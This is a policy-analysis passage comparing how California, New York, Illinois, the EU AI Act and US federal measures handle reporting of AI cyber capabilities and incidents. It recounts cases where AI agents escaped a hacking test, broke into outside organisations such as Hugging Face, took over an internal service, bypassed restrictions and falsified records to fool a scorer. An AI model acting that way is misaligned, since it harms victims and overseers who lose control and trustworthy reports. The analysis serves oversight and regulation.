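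The measurement requires choosing an attacker. Lohn distinguishes nation-states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders, and notes that one organisation can belong to several groups. A model that writes routine malware might greatly increase what a thrill seeker can do but be useless to an intelligence agency. AI may also be blurring the distinctions between these groups further. In a June 2026 analysis of misuse, Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, and that older ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones no longer worked as well.

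A rule also needs a baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These thresholds don't cover cyber capabilities, but a cyber rule would also have to choose a baseline, and in software the baseline changes quickly.

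IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic used Log4Shell, a flaw in very common logging software that became public in December 2021, as an example in a draft framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A model that found the flaw before it was public would have given an attacker a major gain, but identical behaviour today would give none, because ordinary scanners and existing models can already find it.

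A baseline fixed in 2021 would eventually make almost every model reportable. If the baseline moved with the market instead, a long series of models could each add a little capability and nobody would ever have to report. The Frontier Model Forum recommends regular updates to threat models, partly because the balance between attackers and defenders changes. That advice is reasonable for a company but harder to follow for a legislature, which might take years to revise a definition.

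### Autonomy across a whole attack

Another option is to assess whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, rather than its individual skills. It would have to find a target's weak point, get in, move through the network and reach its goal without a person guiding each step. The case for this is that skilled people are scarce, so an attacker who needs an expert at every stage can attack only a few organisations at once. If a model replaced those experts, the attacker would be limited mainly by money.

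A definition based on autonomy also covers the danger seen in the incidents of summer 2026, when agents attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. One based on uplift fits those cases badly because there was no human attacker to help.

But a strict autonomy test would exclude a lot. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would fail a test of acting "without human intervention" because people approved the important steps, though their involvement would have made little difference to the victims. Autonomy also depends heavily on scaffolding, so a developer could truthfully report that its model cannot complete an attack alone, and a customer could add the missing scaffolding a week later.

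### One invented model under six rules

A hypothetical company trains a model called Heron, with 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens of data. It sells Heron only to banks and hospitals, which use it to check their own software. The company tests Heron on 40 unpublished flaws that its own researchers found. Heron receives the code with no hint of where the flaw is, has ten tries at each, and writes working exploits for 20 of them. A person chooses each program, and Heron does nothing after the exploit works.

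| Basis of the rule | Must the company report Heron? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or design | Probably not | Customers have permission to test their own systems |
| Training compute | No | 6 × 10²⁴ operations is below both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
| List of capabilities | Probably | Heron automates discovery and exploitation, though 40 flaws may not be "a wide range" |
| Test threshold | Probably at OpenAI's High level, not at Critical | Critical requires flaws of all severities in many hardened systems |
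| Uplift | Depends on the attacker | A novice gains far more than an expert |
| Autonomy | No | A person chooses the targets and would have to carry out the rest of an attack |

Several of these answers could easily change. Under the American proposal of 2015, Heron would have needed an export licence, which officials would normally have refused, but the 2021 exception would probably let the company sell it to a French bank without one. If thieves stole Heron, its users would no longer have permission, even though the model would be the same.

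The test score isn't fixed either, because it depends on how many tries Heron gets at each flaw. If each try succeeds 7% of the time, a company that allowed only one try would expect Heron to exploit about three of the 40 flaws instead of 20, and it could truthfully report the lower figure.

As an example of uplift, suppose a novice working alone exploits none of the 40 flaws and an expert team exploits 18 in a month. With Heron, each exploits 20 in a day. The novice gains 20 exploits, while the expert team gains only two but finishes about a month sooner. A rule that counted only successes would not capture the time saved. If anyone could already exploit 19 of the flaws by downloading an open-weight model, Heron would add only one.

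A hospital that uses the same mail server as a bank would mainly want to know that a cheap model can now break into half of the programs it was tried on. Under three of the six rules, the hospital would probably not find out.

### Reporting a change instead of a capability

A rule could avoid this problem by requiring a developer to report when a new model, or a new way of using an old one, can do something in cybersecurity that the developer's earlier models could not. For Heron, the relevant comparison might be with its predecessor, which exploited four of the same 40 flaws under the same conditions.

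The developer would then only have to notice that a skill used by both attackers and defenders had improved sharply, not decide whether Heron was a weapon or a defensive tool. This is probably the information defenders need most, because they have had time to prepare for a capability that has been around for two years.

Company policies already include parts of this idea. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if, among other things, it is "net new", meaning nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI. According to a summary titled *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic must publish a new discussion of risk when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its previous risk report.

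A change trigger would also keep working after a model passed the highest threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and by September it had judged Astra to be Critical. Its framework has no higher level, so later improvements would not trigger a duty tied to those levels. A government would presumably still want to know about a successor that could do the same work for a hundredth of the price.

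A rule that tracks sudden improvement must still define which skills count as offensive, but the definition can be much broader than one used to identify dangerous models. "Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities" would be too broad to identify dangerous models, because it would cover nearly all models, but it is adequate for specifying which skills to measure for sudden improvement.

It is harder to decide how large a change should count, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Developers could also avoid reporting a large improvement by splitting it across several small releases. A rule could mostly prevent this by comparing each model with the last one the company reported, instead of the last one it released. A company with no earlier model would need an outside baseline, such as the best open-weight model available at the time.

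A change trigger is also hard to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can't measure any improvement in later models, and the trigger would require a steady supply of harder tests. Both models would also have to be tested with the same tools and number of attempts, or a company could hide an improvement by testing the new model less thoroughly. A large gain in an existing model's capabilities from better scaffolding should probably count too, even though the company had trained nothing new.

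Perhaps the most serious objection concerns capabilities that are new to one company but not to the world. If the rule used the whole market as its baseline, the second developer to reach Astra's level would have nothing to report. Neither would the first developer to release an open-weight model that strong, even though that release could matter more to defenders than Astra did. Using each company's own past models as the baseline avoids this problem. It would produce several reports of roughly the same capability, but a government could use their dates to see how fast the capability was spreading.

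## Which AI incidents must be reported under American state law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report AI incidents. Only California's SB 53 was in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 and use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the AI break-ins so far has clearly met that definition. Older laws in all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, according to Merken and Scarcella, but most of the reported break-ins exposed no such information.

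California and New York require frontier developers of any size to report incidents. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Heron, the hypothetical hacking model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall outside both laws regardless of how many flaws it exploited.

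### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
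- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

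These definitions exclude many of the hacking incidents that people worry about. If thieves copied the weights of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt as a result. If a model stole $900 million from banks on its own, the theft would probably not be reportable either. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 might not be reportable even if it had been much larger, because people approved the important steps and a court could consider that meaningful oversight.

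### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The table compares the three laws. Its source for the RAISE Act as amended is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Its sources for the Illinois law are Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties later |
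| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
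| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties |
| Public access | Reports exempt from public-records law | The same | Specified information exempt |

Law firms describe the start date for incident reporting in Illinois differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to list it among the duties that begin in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and lists separately the duties to publish a safety framework and hire auditors. Incident reporting therefore probably begins in 2027.

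In California and New York, a report must include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the victim, hand over logs or explain what it has fixed. Neither statute requires the developer to notify the victim, so even if California had received a report on time, Australia's Medicare agency might still have been waiting to hear about the incident.

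A developer must report any critical safety incident involving its own models, even when an outside laboratory runs the test, as in the Gemini case. The laboratory, the victim and any other member of the public may also file reports, but the state does not have to review theirs.

Frontier developers of any size must report incidents under the California and New York laws, but only large developers can be fined under those laws for failing to report. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

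### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so Arnold and Llerena rule out every kind of incident except deception, which requires several conditions to hold at once.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was debatable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

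METR found in August that some agents had falsified their records. This strengthened the case that the agents had engaged in deception, although they were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. SB 53 does not specify whether fooling a company's scoring software counts as deceiving the company. Tricking Hugging Face would not be enough, because the deception has to be against the developer.

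The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this condition, because ExploitGym tested hacking on set tasks and, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites any kind of deception. If accepted, that argument would also exempt many of the year's other break-ins, which happened during hacking tests too.

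Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They write that autonomous hacking raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in capability, and this attack was a long way from mass injury or destruction. A reasonable counterargument is that the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and about 700 agents did both. Somebody making that argument would still have to show that similar behaviour could foreseeably kill dozens of people or cost $1 billion, which might be easier if the agents had entered a hospital network instead of a site for sharing models.

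California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The hearing took place 16 days before METR published its findings about falsified records. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law was never meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

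Even if the attack had qualified, requiring a report would have changed little, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it linked its agents to the break-in. California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July.

On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. Reporting this near miss could have mattered more. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have reported it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, while under a 15-day rule the report could have arrived a week after the attack ended. But the takeover injured nobody, so it would have been reportable only if it passed the same deception test.

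### Knowing the answer before reporting the question

More fundamentally, Arnold and Llerena object that the definition is circular. A developer has no duty to report until it knows that a model deceived it and that the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe. But developers learn those things by investigating, and incident reports are supposed to help start investigations. Investigating can take months. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May, and the company's full account came out in late August.

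The developer must explain in the report why the event qualifies. This makes the problem worse, because a company that investigates less thoroughly will find fewer reasons to report.

New York and Illinois partly address this by starting the reporting deadline at a "reasonable belief", so a developer there can't wait for certainty. But the belief must still be about deception and catastrophic risk. On 20 July OpenAI had good grounds to think that its agents had broken into another company, but it could honestly have believed that they had not deceived OpenAI. California and New York also let developers amend a report later, which makes it easier to file early once a duty to report exists but doesn't help developers decide whether it does.

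The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told legislators that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for a more flexible deadline. They agree with Arnold and Llerena that facts emerge slowly. A reporting duty that depended on fewer facts, such as whether a model had entered somebody else's system without permission, would partly satisfy both sides.

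### Why legislators chose a narrow definition

The law's narrowness was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last weeks, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". One change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

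Cost was one of the opponents' concerns. The business groups objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The legislature also declared it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a report that consists of a date and a few short explanations costs little to write. Much of the expense probably comes from deciding whether an event qualifies, which a complicated definition makes harder.

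A better reason is the risk of too many reports. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A developer that runs thousands of tests could overwhelm a state emergency office if it had to report every such action. That risk justifies some threshold, though not necessarily one that requires an injury. The business groups also warned that the state would need to keep the risk information it collected out of the hands of criminals and foreign adversaries.

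Governor Kathy Hochul and the New York legislature aligned the state's bill with California's law, and the stated reason was legal certainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also describes pressure from the technology industry.

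Companies can be fined for misjudging whether an incident must be reported, so certainty is important. Requiring an injury provides that certainty, but the deception category leaves room for dispute. Even after two detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, people can still argue about whether it qualifies.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 because he thought regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The bill was stronger than SB 53 and had the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, who believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

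### Who can change the rules?

The Office of Emergency Services has little power to update SB 53, although a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the Act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act lets the office make rules only to recognise equivalent federal requirements. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January 2027, but its task does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which the legislature would have to change itself. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still described that definition as narrow and the reporting deadline as 15 days.

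New York's office has much more freedom. It can adopt any rules needed to carry out the law and can consider additional reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident. It might therefore require more detailed reports without new legislation. Illinois's emergency management agency can issue guidance in consultation with the Attorney General.

California's first annual summary of reviewed incidents is also due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

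### Do any of these laws require a capability report?

None of the three requires a developer to report a new capability as such. This is a little odd, because the California and New York legislatures both justified incident reporting partly as a way to help the government if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge".

Apart from incident reports, large developers must submit a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In California the summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the state's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Illinois also requires regular summaries.

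On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. If it had sent California a summary just before then, the next would have been due in November, after OpenAI had already told the public. Even that summary might not have mentioned Astra's hacking skills. The summaries must cover risks from internal use, such as a model evading its developer's oversight, but a finding that Astra can break into a well-defended browser is mostly about what other people could do with it.

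The duty also applies only if the developer has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule gives companies a reason to assess less, unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess internal risks. The state can fine them for not following it.

California and New York require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Developers can publish the summary on the day of release, which gives defenders no time to prepare.

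The states also differ on who may see the confidential summaries. New York's office may send them to other government bodies. California must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Its provision for passing reports to the federal government covers incidents and employees' warnings but doesn't mention these summaries. A federal cyber agency, or a company running part of the power grid, would probably still learn about a model like Astra from its developer.

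## Which must be reported under European law?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, and its accompanying code of practice covers more kinds of hacking than the three American state laws do. Developers who follow the code also tell the regulator about a new model's dangerous capabilities before they sell it. But the Act mainly regulates products, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that escapes from a test before anyone can buy it.

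### Two separate duties

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include some software for screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that a company selling such a system must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, which can order a product recall. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system. Under the draft, the company must report even when its system causes harm indirectly, for example when the system analyses a patient's results wrongly and a doctor then makes a harmful decision.

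For now, Article 73 has little bearing on hacking, because it covers high-risk systems and a general-purpose model does not become one just because it can write exploits. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Few companies are likely to be filing Article 73 reports yet.

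Article 55(1)(c) is much more relevant. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

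### What makes an incident serious?

Under Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it has one of these results, even indirectly:

- somebody dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- somebody's fundamental rights suffer because of a breach of the EU laws that protect them;
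- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

This threshold is much lower than California's. One death is enough, and a model's theft of $900 million from banks would probably count as serious harm to property. However, the definition does not mention hacking, and DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

The draft guidance on Article 73 counts a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's mail server and reads the staff's messages, but nobody is hurt and the hospital keeps running. The break-in might breach fundamental rights, since EU law protects privacy, but one hospital's email might not be enough to meet the guidance's threshold.

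The Commission has tried to close this gap by including cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents in its guidelines on general-purpose models. But Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding, so a company could argue in court that a breach with no further harm is not a serious incident under the Act.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Developers can comply in other ways, but signatories have agreed to specific deadlines where the Act only forbids "undue delay". The table compares these deadlines with those in Article 73, using the accounts by act legal and Latham & Watkins.

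| Outcome | Article 73, for high-risk systems | Code, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
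| Infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |

A cyberattack has a shorter reporting deadline than a death. One reason could be that an attack may still be spreading when the developer learns of it, and other organisations can protect themselves if they hear about it in time.

The Code asks for far more information than California does. The first report must cover:

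- the dates of the incident;
- the harm and the victims;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available evidence of its involvement;
- the developer's response;
- what the developer recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and any failed safeguards, and describe any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as near misses. The developer updates the AI Office every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then files a final report within 60 days. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

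At first, a developer only has to report what it knows and record what is missing. This avoids much of the circularity in California's law, because the developer can report before it has worked out why the model acted as it did. It also makes it harder for a developer to justify a delay by saying it was waiting to finish its investigation, as OpenAI did in Australia. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

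The five-day deadline could also have applied to the agents' takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of a developer's own model weights, so a breach does not have to involve somebody else's computers. If the takeover was serious enough, and the Code covers tests, OpenAI's report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. A regulator could not have done much in one day, but preparing the report might have made OpenAI's leaders look more closely at what their agents were doing.

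### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite it for the main weakness in the case for a duty to report, which is that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. On that view, the duty depends heavily on the Commission's non-binding guidelines. However, OpenAI would have had trouble using this argument because it had signed a code that lists cyberattacks.

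A bigger dispute is whether the Act covers the test at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exclusion, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. He calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

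Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. He told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as though its developer had put it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission reads the law differently. An official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

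Parts of the Act's text support the Commission. Under Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Article 55(1)(b), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies to a test meant to be contained.

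These replies are reasonable but not conclusive. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 55 might mean only the development of models that later go on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Only the EU's courts can settle the matter, but the Commission's reading better fits the purpose of an early warning system, since people outside a laboratory need protection from an escaped model whether or not it is on sale.

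OpenAI could also argue that the duties in Article 55 never applied to the model mainly responsible, because they may begin only when a developer places a model on the market. The Next Web notes that, according to OpenAI, this was an internal research model that it never released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already on sale in Europe.

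This is probably the best argument that OpenAI was required to report. OpenAI could answer that customers never had access to the tested version, which ran without the usual safeguards. But switching off a model's safeguards does not obviously turn it into a different model, and if it did, developers could escape many duties.

The reply works only because a released model happened to take part. If the next attack involves only an unreleased model, the developer will have a much stronger case for not reporting it, even if the attack does more damage. The Commission's condition that an incident must affect the EU market creates another gap. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal affected Australian agencies, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to the Commission, even though the same model could have done the same to a European portal.

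Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents that happen before release, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a new mechanism. Lawmakers are also considering whether to amend the Act, according to MLex. An amendment would take longer but would give companies and courts a firmer answer than more guidance would.

### What OpenAI reported, and how the AI Office responded

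OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and may have done so quickly. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI gave notice by 21 July. It had linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so the notice came well within five days. A company can file a report without accepting that it had to.

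OpenAI's record on other incidents is less clear. The Next Web says OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says it did not. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI reported the incident only after outside researchers exposed it.

The same Euractiv article describes an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which is easy to do because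 the definition is vague.

On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures. It can restrict a model on the EU market or recall it, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for supplying incomplete information. The unit responsible for these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

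The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. On 9 October, a panel of independent experts that advises the Commission held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The experts were worried that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews.

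Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent requests for information. OpenAI's case concerned Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerned a model that got into three outside organisations.

The Commission's public statements are less specific. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on the same day that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that Virkkunen did not name the companies, and had said the week before that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The topics of the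 requests closely match those Soares described in September, before the Euronews report, so it is hard to tell how much of this is an investigation of two incidents and how much is routine supervision.

Euronews did not report any finding that either company had broken the Act. Fischer and Presta described the investigation on 30 November and still thought it unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the attack.

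### What developers must report about capabilities

The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission when a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, gives them two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model is finished, but the threshold is based on training compute, which is a poor guide to how well a model can hack.

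Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, is too small to require notice to the Commission. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, considering factors such as its autonomy and the tools it can use, but it would first have to learn what Heron could do.

The Code's Safety and Security Model Report is much closer to a capability report. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer must submit it to the AI Office before releasing a model with systemic risk and update it as the risks change. The report covers the risks the developer identified, how it analysed and reduced them, how the model behaves, and what external evaluators found. Cyber offence is one of the risks every signatory must assess. The developer must file the report even if nothing has gone wrong. California and New York also require large developers to describe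 their risk assessments, but only in a published summary that can appear on the day of release.

The Code also requires each signatory to write a safety framework that sorts risks into measurable tiers, and to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days after the developer finalises it. The estimate could give the Office months of warning that a developer expects a model as capable as Astra, though it can easily be wrong.

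The framework must include at least one tier that the developer's models have not yet reached. By September OpenAI had judged Astra to be Critical, the top tier in its Preparedness Framework, so a company in its position would presumably have to define a higher tier. The Office could then use that tier to track further improvements.

The Model Report's main weakness is its timing. The Code requires it only before release, and Astra was released weeks after OpenAI first suspected that the model might be Critical. The report also goes to the AI Office, but most of the people who need to prepare work elsewhere, such as at companies that make mail servers or run power grids. A developer that kept a model like Astra entirely for its own use would apparently never have to submit a report.

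## What has the US federal government required or asked for?

No federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to tell the government what their models can do, or to report when a model has broken into someone's computer. Developers did have a federal duty to report capabilities for about a year, starting in early 2024. Since then the government has relied mostly on voluntary promises, though in June 2026 it also used its export powers to take two models off the market.

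| Date | Step | Does it bind? | Legal authority | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reporting duty in President Biden's order | Yes, until January 2025 | Defense Production Act | Capabilities |
| September 2024 | Proposed quarterly reports | No, as the rule never became final | The same | Capabilities |
| June 2026 | Government access to models before release | No | Executive order | Capabilities |
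| 12 June 2026 | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Yes | Export controls | Neither, as it stopped access and required no report |
| 29 September 2026 | Accord with six companies | No | None | Internal controls and audits |
| October 2026 | Demand for immediate disclosure | Worded as a duty, with no stated penalty | No reporting statute | Incidents |
| 16 October 2026 | Joint practices of three agencies | No | Guidance | Incidents and near misses |
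| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines under the accord | No | None | Internal controls and audits |

### A duty that lasted a year

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of safety tests. Pending testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the order listed what those results should cover, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them.

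The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence and gather information about it. Anyone who wilfully withholds information demanded under the Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives. Critics argued that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies in an emergency, and that using it for routine supervision of software companies stretched it beyond that purpose. The duty ended before a court ruled on this argument.

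In September 2024 the department proposed a regular reporting schedule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Every quarter, a company would tell the department if it planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

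The proposal could have given the government notice of a large model before training began, but information about what the model could do would have arrived much more slowly. Had it applied in 2026, OpenAI could have waited until the autumn round of reports to disclose its August suspicions about Astra. Because the order covered only the tests companies chose to run, it also rewarded weak testing, as the state laws do.

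President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, and the department never finalized its proposal. A duty that rests on an executive order is weak because the next president can revoke it. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed incident response instead. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's advice that the government promote AI incident response as part of existing emergency plans. The quoted passage does not require anyone to report incidents, although reporting would make responding easier.

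### Thirty days' access and a forced withdrawal

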